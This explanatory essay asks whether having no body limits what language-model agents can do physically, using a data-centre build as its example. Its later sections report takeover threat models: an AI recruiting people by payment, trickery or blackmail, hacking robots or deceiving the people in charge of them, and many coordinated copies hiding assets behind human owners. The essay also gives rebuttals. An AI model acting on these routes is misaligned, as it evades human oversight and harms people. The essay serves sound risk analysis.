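# Does lacking a body stop a language model from carrying out large physical projects?

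## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People often object that AI systems could not carry out large physical projects because they have no hands. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that its developers train mainly to predict text. One such project is a data centre, a building full of computers together with the electrical supply and cooling plant that keep them running. Somebody has to pour the foundations, hang the cable trays and connect the pipes, and a program that produces text can do none of this. According to this objection, a language model could therefore never build a data centre.

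A common objection is that an AI without a body can do little in the physical world. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from 2023, gives a short version, that computers cannot hurt anyone because they have no arms and legs. *Memetic Judo #2* gives a longer one, that a strong AI has very few ways to affect the world as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, and that it would be unlikely to turn on people while it depends on them for servers and electricity. Both posts state the objection in order to rebut it, but Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes it seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the missing body the best possible counterargument to his own claim that a huge population of very capable AI systems could take over the world. He replies that such systems could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and that people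 already do plenty on behalf of someone they have never met.

The answer matters most for catastrophic risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American in 2025, listed four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. Lacking a body might rule out two of them, control over key physical systems and the ability to carry on without people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls an AI with the latter ability "self-sufficient AI". If lacking a body does rule these out, it limits the risk however clever the models become; otherwise, the protection has to come from something else.

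### Models, agents and tools

A language model on its own is a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the model, which it treats as an engine, from the AI system, which joins one or more models to other components such as a user interface. The common objection that a language model has no body tends to blur the two. A model alone cannot build a data centre, but it also cannot save a file or send an email. AI systems routinely save files and send emails because other software acts on what the model writes.

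An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call, such as a browser, a payment account or a machine's control interface. For example, the operator of a data centre might ask an agent to get a failing cooling pump replaced.

1. The program that runs the loop puts the goal into the model's input, along with the latest reading: flow through pump 3 has dropped by a third since Monday.
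2. The model writes a request to search the maintenance records. The program runs the search and adds what it finds (the make, the model number, the pipe size) to the input.
3. The model uses a browser to find two suppliers with a matching pump and writes to both. One can deliver on Thursday.
4. The model orders the pump through the operator's payment account, inside a spending limit, and books a fitter for Thursday afternoon.
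5. Once the fitter reports that the new pump is in, the model asks for the flow reading again. If it is still low, the model asks the fitter for a photograph of the pipework and carries on from there.

The model produced only text and requests to software, while a driver moved the pump and a fitter bolted it down. The fifth step is easy to leave out when describing agents, but it separates getting a pump replaced from merely buying one. An agent that stopped at the invoice couldn't find out that the supplier had sent the wrong size.

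Some tools control physical equipment without needing a fitter. They work through actuators, which are devices such as valves, motors and switches that turn a signal into a physical effect. If the operator had also given the agent access to the cooling controls, the agent could have started a standby pump on Monday. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes robots in the same way. A software update gives the agent access to the robot's sensors and actuators, and the model receives sensor data and sends back commands. The robot is then another tool, though an awkward one to use. In robotics tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a separate neural network trained to turn high-level commands into joint movements.

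"Text model" is an outdated name for the leading systems. Isola, who works at MIT, uses "LLM" (large language model) for agents such as Claude, which he says evolved from language models but can now handle other kinds of data and operate complete computers. McNulty (2026) is mostly critical of such systems in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, but accepts that ChatGPT and Gemini can analyse images and video. A current model could therefore look at the fitter's photograph. Isola also suggests that the newest models, Fable and Astra, are starting to overcome the slow responses and weak spatial sense that made researchers doubt whether a language model could steer a robot directly. He bases this on recent demonstrations and admits that the debate continues.

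### Embodiment and grounding

Embodiment means having one's own sensors and moving parts with which to perceive and act on the physical world. Researchers define it differently. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, require only spatial presence in the physical world. The neuroscientists whose work McNulty describes also require a constant exchange of signals between brain, body and surroundings, including signals from inside the body that keep an organism stable.

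An agent that rents a robot arm for an hour has the use of a body, but whether that makes it embodied is mostly a matter of definition, and much depends on the words "of one's own". The arm lifts the same load under any definition, so an engineer who cares about the load can ignore the question. It matters to someone who thinks that a mind learns from long acquaintance with one particular body, because an hour's rental doesn't provide that.

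Grounding is the connection of words or internal states to the things they are about, through perception, action or other feedback. When the pump agent's input contains "flow is low", the phrase comes from a meter in a real pipe, and the meter's reading changes after somebody opens a valve. This grounding is thin, but the agent gets it without a body. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding, which a body supplies, but that a digital agent can get it in other ways.

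### Three claims inside one objection

"It has no body" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another in the middle of an argument.

One claim is that a system that has never lifted, pushed or dropped anything cannot understand physical work, however much it has read about it. Akila Kadambi, lead author of the paper that McNulty reports on, thinks more generally that AI does not truly understand the real world because it does not experience it. Her example is a cluster of moving dots that traces a person walking. People recognise the walker at once, while AI systems may take the dots for a constellation. The example shows a gap in perception, but it does not show how far such gaps extend to tasks like deciding the order in which trades work on a building site.

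Another is a claim about means: the model may understand the work perfectly well but has nothing to do it with. This "arms and legs" version concerns access to people, money and machines, all of which can change without any change in the model, so the claim could be true now and false later. RAND, an American research institute, raises the possibility that one software update could turn millions of robots already in use into a body for AI-enabled adversaries. The remark in *Memetic Judo #2* about servers and electricity concerns a different question, whether AI systems could do without people altogether. A system might be able to direct hired contractors to build a data centre and still collapse within weeks if the contractors vanished.

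Another claim, about reliability, is that models make too many mistakes for untidy conditions, such as when drawings do not match the site, a delivery arrives short, or a subcontractor stops answering the phone. Isola concedes a version of this for robots, noting that an agent takes a long time between commands and that steering a robot through one may be less reliable than using established robotic systems, especially where safety is at stake.

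Small error rates matter on a large project because they compound over many steps. Suppose each step goes right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the job. A task of 100 steps then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Most mistakes on a building site cost money but don't end the project, so real projects tolerate more errors than this calculation assumes. Still, catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them, and whether the agent has a body is not a variable in the calculation.

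People often treat an answer to one of these claims as an answer to all of them. The If Anyone Builds It page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that an AI with direct use of the internet can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. This is a strong reply about means, but taken literally it treats access and skill as the same thing. A person with a phone and a bank account has every channel that a construction manager uses, but most such people would do the job very badly.

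The same confusion occurs among sceptics. Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may need a body, but they hold that an agent does not need such intuition to reach its goals in a digital environment. This leaves open how much physical intuition an agent needs when its goal is a finished building and other people do the lifting. A critic who cited their concession as proof that a language model is useless on site would be reading too much into it.

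### The remote-person comparison

One test of whether lacking a body explains a model's failure at a task is whether a competent person could do the task with only a computer, a phone and money. If so, the failure must come from the model's knowledge, its reliability or the permissions it has.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes an AI that has no human body but can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". Amodei's definition of powerful AI likewise includes every interface available to a person working virtually, such as video, mouse and keyboard, and covers ordering materials and giving directions to people. Both writers assume the skill as well as the access, so the passages show what would follow if a model could do these things but aren't evidence that any existing model can.

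Ordering the pump easily passes the test, while neither the person nor the model can pass it by tightening the bolts, but the person can hire a fitter. A great deal of construction already works this way. The people who direct a data-centre project do little of the manual work themselves, from the purchase of the land to the final tests of the cooling plant. *The A.I. Boom Is Creating a New Market for the Physical Economy* (2026), an Observer opinion piece by a financial-technology founder who works with trades businesses, reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named the availability of electricians as the biggest obstacle to the company's data-centre expansion, ahead of power, land and permits. It also cites an estimate that American construction was short of roughly 439,000 workers in late 2025. A model in charge of such a project would face the same shortage as Smith, and having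 a body does not help him solve it.

The comparison with a remote worker is imperfect, because a remote worker can get in a car and look at the site in an emergency. A stricter version from Cold Takes removes this option by placing a large population of skilled humans on another planet, where they can act on Earth only through the internet. A person can also open a bank account or pass an identity check, while an agent usually needs somebody to do these things for it. In Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, an agent has to earn a set sum of money and produce all the ideas itself, while a cooperative human transfers funds, completes online verification and gets past websites' bot checks. The agent's dependence on that human comes from law and website policy, so it would remain even if the agent had a body.

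Some of the differences between a person and a language model favour the model. Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them. Concrete, for example, takes the same time to cure however fast the AI works.

The comparison with a remote person is weakest against the claim about understanding, because that person has spent decades in a body, lifting things, overtightening screws and misjudging whether furniture will fit through a door. When the person succeeds by phone where a model fails, the reason might be that the model has no such past experience, but it can't be the model's present lack of hands, since the person has no hands on the site either.

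## The argument that understanding physical work requires a body

Some philosophers and psychologists think that nobody could understand a pump repair without past experience in a body, and that a language model therefore only appears to understand it. They give different arguments for this view and do not all mean the same thing by "understand".

### Why a body might be necessary

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs then followed rules that programmers had written, and Dreyfus thought skilled people mostly do not work this way. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver hears and feels when to change and would struggle to state a rule. Dreyfus came to call this skilful coping, and he thought it depended on having a body and on caring how things turn out. On this view, a fitter's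 feel for when a bolt is tight enough does not consist of facts he could write down.

Language models do not run on hand-written rules, so the part of the argument that criticises such rules does not apply to them. But they do learn mainly from what people have written, and if skilful coping is never written down, a model cannot learn it from text.

Another argument concerns meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) sums up the answer that Harnad and others gave: a symbol has meaning only if the senses connect it to the environment, so the word "water" needs some contact with water.

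The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this argument with a story in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it cannot connect the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears and sticks.

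The story fits the question well because the octopus is in much the same position as a model that advises a fitter by text. But it favours the sceptic more than the real case does. The octopus has read only one couple's messages, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and weapons, and most leading models can also process a photograph of the sticks. The model could certainly send some advice, though people dispute whether this amounts to understanding.

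Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones, who study language and cognition, emphasize action. They use the word "affordances" for the uses an object offers a body. An upturned bucket, for example, affords standing on to reach a valve, but a cardboard box of the same size does not. People see this at once from what they know of their own weight and reach, even if they have never read a sentence about buckets and valves. Building workers improvise like this all day, so affordances are the part of the argument most relevant to construction.

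The enactive approach to cognitive science treats thinking as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this approach to language models. A living body breaks down unless it keeps acting to maintain itself, a condition that enactive researchers call precariousness. On this account, people talk to keep shared activities from going wrong, and they have something to lose if they fail. A language model has no body, takes no part in a shared life and has nothing at stake, so Birhane and McGann conclude that present models cannot be linguistic agents in the way that humans are.

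They also reject the assumption that a dataset can contain a whole language, because speech includes gestures, tone, hesitation and things left unsaid. For example, a manager who asks a subcontractor whether the concrete will be ready by Friday may learn more from a pause that a transcript would omit than from the "yes" that follows it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) takes the strongest position, arguing that a body's physical limits, its energy costs and its link between sensing and moving are part of what intelligence is. It describes language models as encountering the physical world only through descriptions that humans supply. That is true of a plain chatbot but not of an agent that reads a flow meter. However, the paper also relies on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that bodily experience shapes concepts while they are forming. If they are right, connecting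 a meter after training may be too late to shape the model's concepts.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known critic of language models. He told an audience in April 2026 that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He mainly objects that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. He wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model could test a plan internally before acting.

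In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car drives itself everywhere without human help, although teenagers learn to drive in hours (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He thinks that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because they are predictable, unlike most of what happens in the world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for industrial sensor data.

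LeCun also argues from the amount of data, in a video interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes just through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

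The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it seems, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before it, while text is much less repetitive. Children who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes, yet they grow up as intelligent as other people.

LeCun wants to train systems on video, images, audio and scientific data, all of which a computer can receive without a body, so strictly speaking none of this is an argument for a body. He accepts, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, that current models are useful and have a market, but he denies that they lead to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial stake in the alternative, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. His examples of robots and cars depend on fast perception and movement, so they are good evidence about what would be hard for a model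 doing the fitter's job itself, but weaker evidence about whether it could hire the fitter.

### From missing body to failed project

Chalmers states one version of the argument about thought in three lines: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models lack genuine thought. To reach a conclusion about data centres, the argument needs another premise:

1. A language model has never had a body.
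2. Understanding physical work requires having had a body.
3. Directing physical work well requires understanding it in that sense.
4. So a language model cannot direct physical work well.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether understanding requires a body. But the argument applies to a building project only if directing one well requires this kind of understanding, and people seldom defend that claim. Without it, someone could accept everything in Harnad and conclude only that a model had built a data centre without understanding what it was doing.

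Birhane and McGann write that a language model's output is no more the same thing as human language than an Airbus is a guide to how hummingbirds fly. The analogy is a good argument against using chatbots to learn about the human mind. But an Airbus does fly, even though it flies differently from a hummingbird, so the analogy does not show that a model must work like a human mind to carry out a physical project.

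A sceptic can still argue that a system without understanding would perform badly by explaining how it would fail. Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown, tries to do this in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient. In his example, people reject the sentence "the fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system with no idea of size could reject it too, if it had learned a separate grammatical rule about which nouns can go inside which. With enough text, it could learn a huge number of such rules and nearly always give the right answer.

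Spiegel thinks that language models work somewhat like this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that such models build a picture of the world behind the text. Spiegel replies that later analysis found shortcuts in the model that do not hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if it had not been played before a neighbouring square. He adds that Othello is an unusually easy case because two people can play it with pen and paper, but they cannot sweep a floor that way.

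If he is right, a model should do well in ordinary situations but make mistakes in unusual ones, where its shortcuts no longer match the facts. People can test this by checking how models perform. His pen-and-paper test also partly undercuts his argument, because a large part of running a building project (the schedule, orders, contracts and payment claims) is already paperwork.

### Replies from grounding and from thought

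Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. To support this, they define intelligence as four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not require grounding, since models predict text very well from statistics. The other three do require grounding, in their view, but a digital environment can provide it. To learn what causes what, an agent has to act and see what changes, in surroundings that behave consistently, as a file system does.

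Ma and Narayanan's argument depends heavily on their definition of general intelligence. Spiegel thinks a general intelligence must be able to repair a car and untie a knot, and he would not accept a list of abilities that leaves these out. Ma and Narayanan also address tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but seldom write down. They answer that images, sound and other inputs together can convey what text alone cannot, and they cite systems that learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual input. They concede that physical intuition may need a body, because learning from such inputs is inefficient compared with learning through a body. This concession covers much of what Dreyfus cared about.

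Chalmers disputes the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental imagery. To keep the case simple, he has the being start with arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems incoherent, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless someone can show what rules it out.

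Chalmers then considers theories that would rule this out. One holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. This is convincing for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reads the research on human concepts as supporting the theory for only some of them. He reaches a similar conclusion about theories that tie thought to the body or to movement. It is much more plausible that some thinking involves the body than that all of it does. Even if all human thinking did, a different kind of system might think in another way.

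Chalmers accepts that a being without senses could think only some kinds of thought, and he does not argue that language models think. Arithmetic is also very different from plumbing. Physical work uses both abstract concepts like "two" and sensory concepts like "red". Calculating which late delivery will delay the opening relies mostly on the first kind, while recognising a cross-threaded bolt by feel relies mostly on the second. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a model could keep the schedule than to the claim that it could talk a novice through a stuck bolt.

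A different answer is that a model might not need grounding of its own if it can rely on the grounding that human language already has. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes grounding through senses and movement, through reliable channels of information from the world, and through taking part in a community whose members give each other reasons. It concludes that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, a model adds nothing to the connection between human language and the world, and can only lose some of it by making things up. That may be enough to get a pump replaced, because a fitter who reads the agent's instruction to "tighten the flange bolts in a star pattern" already knows what tightening is.

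Finally, even if the sceptics are right that only a system with a body can come to understand physical work, developers could train AI systems in robot bodies and copy the result to as many machines as they liked. Models trained on text alone would still lack that understanding, but people who worry about what AI systems might do have little reason to care which kind of system does it. The need for bodies would affect the timing more than the outcome. Spiegel points out that the method behind language models relied on huge amounts of text and images that already existed, and that there is no comparable store of bodily experience.

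### Competence through slow practice

A separate argument holds that competence comes from practice in the real world, which is slow. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of meaning, and it would apply even to a system that already had a body. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, uses it against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything by improving their own design in isolation inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

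Reed argues that models become good at what they practise. For most tasks, the text they learn from contains description and advice but no record of anyone doing the task, which he compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the written code is the work itself. For tasks with no such record, learning more from each example does not help, because there are no examples to learn from. He also distrusts simulation, because a system confined to a data centre cannot check whether a higher score in the simulation means more skill outside it. Even in programming, he reports, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on a popular test. He adds that some information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until people make choices.

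One objection is that a system could be deployed knowing little and learn very quickly on the job. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to develop it on. He admits that his essay is bombastic and partly guesswork. It also assumes that skills from one kind of training carry over poorly to others, which could turn out to be wrong.

Large projects make the shortage of practice worse because their feedback arrives late. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build. Agents working on 100 sites at once would gather 200 site-years of experience in that time, more than any human career. But however many sites they worked on, they would not learn until the end of the second year whether a decision from the first month had caused the cooling to fail its final tests.

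### Whether feedback from tools and sensors counts

An agent that opens a valve, reads a flow meter and adjusts the valve again is interacting with a physical system. Whether this is the kind of interaction that understanding requires depends on what one thinks a body contributes to understanding.

Ma and Narayanan clearly accept interaction through tools, and they cite experiments in which language models performed better once they could use tools and see the results. Reed's argument also allows for it. He says models could get the practice they lack if more of the world were connected to software interfaces, or if agents acted directly, through computers now and robots later. Chalmers's working definition of sensing is deliberately broad and requires only input from the outside world. By that definition, an agent with a flow meter has a sense, though a very narrow one, so the argument from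 a lack of senses no longer applies to it.

Birhane and McGann would still object, because nothing happens to the agent if the pump fails. LeCun wants a system that can predict what will happen before the valve opens, and the meter only shows the result afterward. Learning from the result may waste only an afternoon with a cooling pump, but it is dangerous with a valve above a room full of live switchgear.

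A meter reading goes into the model's input and helps it finish that job, but it normally leaves the model itself unchanged. A fitter gets better at replacing pumps with practice, but an agent could arrange a thousand replacements without improving unless it saves notes or the developer later trains a model on the records. Reed's argument therefore depends more on who collects the records and whether they use them for training than on whether the feedback comes through a hand.

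### What each side predicts about practical tasks

We can predict almost nothing about building sites from Chalmers's argument, or from Harnad's alone. Birhane and McGann imply that models are weak where much goes unsaid, as with the subcontractor's pause, but they do not claim that models must fail at any particular job. Even if a theory of meaning is right that a system's words mean nothing to it, the system could still do the work.

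Spiegel goes further, expecting that combining models of text, images and action will not, in the near term, produce a system with human-level ability in movement planning, reasoning about physical handling, or social coordination. Social coordination would matter a great deal to an agent in charge of contractors. LeCun's view implies that an agent will have trouble wherever an action has consequences that its data didn't cover, and he thinks that researchers might at best be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes systematic errors in basic physical reasoning to a lack of physical grounding, though it describes the research as sparse.

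On the other side, Ma and Narayanan would expect agents to do well wherever software gives them consistent feedback, and to remain poor at judging how things feel and move. Reed would expect agents' skill to be uneven and to improve one trade at a time, as companies put agents to work and collect the results.

These predictions differ most clearly over time. If agents lack practice, they should misjudge weight, reach and fit less often as developers train new models on the records of finished jobs, but if they lack something that only a body can provide, they should keep making these mistakes however many projects they direct.

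## Two views of what a missing body prevents in practice

People who agree that AI may become very clever can still disagree about what it could get done. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics in his newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that even a brilliant system would make slow progress in the physical world and would need people for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book has a companion site called If Anyone Builds It, think that an internet connection would give such a system most of what it needed, as does Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes. They disagree with Lee about repairs, wages, permits and robots, and would still do so even if everyone agreed about what words mean to a model.

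### Who repairs the machines

Lee's argument starts from maintenance, because people look after the power lines, fibre-optic cables, delivery lorries and replacement servers that a data centre depends on. In a line that readers quote under a 2023 essay on Understanding AI, he wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix an overhead line or an underground cable, or to replace a failing server. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises a broader version of the argument that he had made earlier at Vox. Machines need people for energy, raw materials and repair, and Lee thought that handing the repairs to robots led to an infinite regress, because robots able to service every machine in the world would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them.

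Robots that repair other robots also need repair, but two that can repair each other do not need a third, just as doctors can treat other doctors. A population of robots can keep itself running if it can make repairs and spare parts faster than the robots wear out.

Lee's more recent argument, in his debate with Cotra in Asterisk, does concern quantities of this kind. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype humanoid robot, in his illustration, might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. Suppose that a robot saves its owner $200 in wages each working day and that each repair costs $1,500. If it breaks down every week, it saves $1,000 between repairs, so its owner loses money. If an equally intelligent robot breaks down once every 13 weeks, it saves $13,000 between repairs.

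Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. National Geographic's *The robot revolution has arrived* described them rolling around Milton Keynes and other cities in Europe and the United States. Lee had seen them at George Mason University six years before the debate and had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots were simple, drove at four miles an hour, and worked. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee admits he cannot say exactly why, but he suspects some combination of thin profit margins, the human labour the robots need, and the engineering required to make them more reliable and easier to repair.

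Lee's other example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. He says that about ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard. A car that met 100 awkward situations a day would get one wrong every day at 99%, but only one every 100 days at 99.99%. Lee accepts that Waymo's technology now basically works, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and winning regulators' approval take time.

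He also argues that the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. Companies usually find it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk. He expects this to continue, with machines doing 95% to 99% of many jobs and people doing the rest. Much of the remaining work is far from any factory, up telephone poles, in crawl spaces or at a particular mine in Chile. If four people each work 40 hours a week at a remote site and machines take over 99% of their work, only about an hour and a half remains each week, but somebody still has to live close enough to do it. Steel for Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* gives plumbing as an example of work that is difficult to automate because the sites vary, there are more exceptions than rules, and the work needs very fine handling.

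### Why adoption may take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, based on the history of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. Each progresses at its own speed, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

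Narayanan lists the causes of delay in slides on the World Bank's website. Developers have to turn a capable system into a reliable one, users have to learn how to work with it, and organisations, laws and norms have to change. He thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which took decades for self-driving cars. He compares the delay to the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and they gained little until they rearranged the factory around small motors on each machine. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell points out that nobody can speed up such changes by buying more chips.

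All of this is compatible with models being capable. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan grants that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. According to the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, he has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. An AI system making those decisions would in effect direct the company's staff, suppliers and building sites.

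Slow adoption across an economy is also weak evidence about a single project. Some factory owners rebuilt early while most waited, and a company that builds data centres for AI has more money and more reason to automate than most. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to play down AI's impact. Some of the limits would still hold back an early adopter. A planning authority may take just as long to grant a permit however good the applicant's software is, and if agents are unreliable, early adopters will have that problem too.

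### The case that a connection is enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could get people's help by paying them, tricking them, blackmailing them or simply asking. They note that when OpenAI withdrew the 4o version of ChatGPT, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to build a following. In another of their examples, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

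They also think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. A clever enough AI could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving the people in charge, or companies might give it a fleet voluntarily. On this view, a delay in AI offers little protection, because more robots will exist by the time the AI is ready to use them. They add that a superintelligent system might manage without robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

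The parade and the 4o protest show that software without a body can get many people to act. But going out for an evening or making a complaint takes little effort, and an electrician will not spend two weeks wiring switchgear for the same reasons. Paying people is a more plausible way to get such work done, as with the fitter who replaces the pump. Governments could forbid AI systems to spend money, but one of Lee's readers on Understanding AI expected extreme economic pressure against such a rule.

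Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes depends on how many copies of an AI could run at once, and does not require AI to be cleverer than people. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. He takes these very uncertain inputs from a report by Cotra, choosing values that fit an arrival date of around 2036.

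These copies could earn money and recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. The property would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. The AI systems would not need an ally for some purchases. Karnofsky points out that they could sign a contract digitally and pay from a bank account, and that customers can rent servers from Amazon without appearing in person.

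Karnofsky openly assumes that the AI systems coordinate with each other against humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this requires a huge population of systems to work together very smoothly. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that he leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of events. On a construction project, 300 million AI planners would also leave the shortage of electricians unchanged.

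### Whether people would cooperate

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a confined AI to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. The comparison shows that a person can direct others without being able to reach them physically. But a jailed boss usually built his organisation while he was free. He has deputies who have known him for years and whom people outside fear. An AI with a new bank account has no such organisation. The comparison also relies on successful cases, since bosses who lost control soon after their arrest are not used as examples.

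Lee made much the same objection at Vox in 2014. Electronic Design reports that he argued that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power, and that any plausible plan to take over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people. A reply to a reader on Understanding AI, evidently by Lee, adds that people trust those they feel connected to, and that talking face to face persuades better than a phone call, which persuades better than text. An AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. The reply offers no experimental evidence, and AI systems can now hold spoken conversations, so the handicap may be smaller than he supposed.

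Employers do not need this kind of loyalty for ordinary work, because people turn up for the pay. Loyalty matters when the work is secret or illegal, as Lee's reply to Karnofsky illustrates. Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build a robot army. In most developed countries a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory is for. The workers will realise what they are making, and some will report it. Building on a remote island might require ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could produce small arms but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligent system might think of something he cannot.

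Nearly all of these obstacles come from the need for secrecy. A company that wants a data centre can state its purpose on the permit application and send a human director to the meeting, even if an AI system makes the decisions. Lee's reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI could secretly build an army, but only weak reason to doubt that it could direct a lawful building project. Karnofsky's human-owned property falls between these two cases. If the building is an ordinary data centre, the people laying its cables would see nothing to report, even if they would object to what its computers are for.

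An AI might also take over an existing organisation. Another of Lee's readers gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where staff take items from shelves and pack them as the computer system directs. An AI in control of that system could send goods anywhere without persuading anyone in the warehouse. Lee found the example interesting but could not see how to get from there to taking over the world. He still recommends keeping weapons and other key infrastructure out of AI's control, which makes sense only if an AI with that kind of access could do serious harm without a body.

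### Whether robots will be late again

Lee infers from delivery robots and self-driving cars that physical products nearly always take longer than people expect. Two examples are a small sample, and the delays had different causes. By his own account, self-driving cars were delayed mostly by software, so better AI might shorten a similar delay next time. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots, too, are held back more by their control systems than by their bodies. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* goes further and argues that accurate simulations would produce enough training data to let existing robots do nearly everything their hardware allows.

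Hardware may still be a separate limit. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and applies just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told Nautilus, in *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are not close to human dexterity. Lee allows that if robots with poor hands became cheap and reliable, people could work around this limit by redesigning other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

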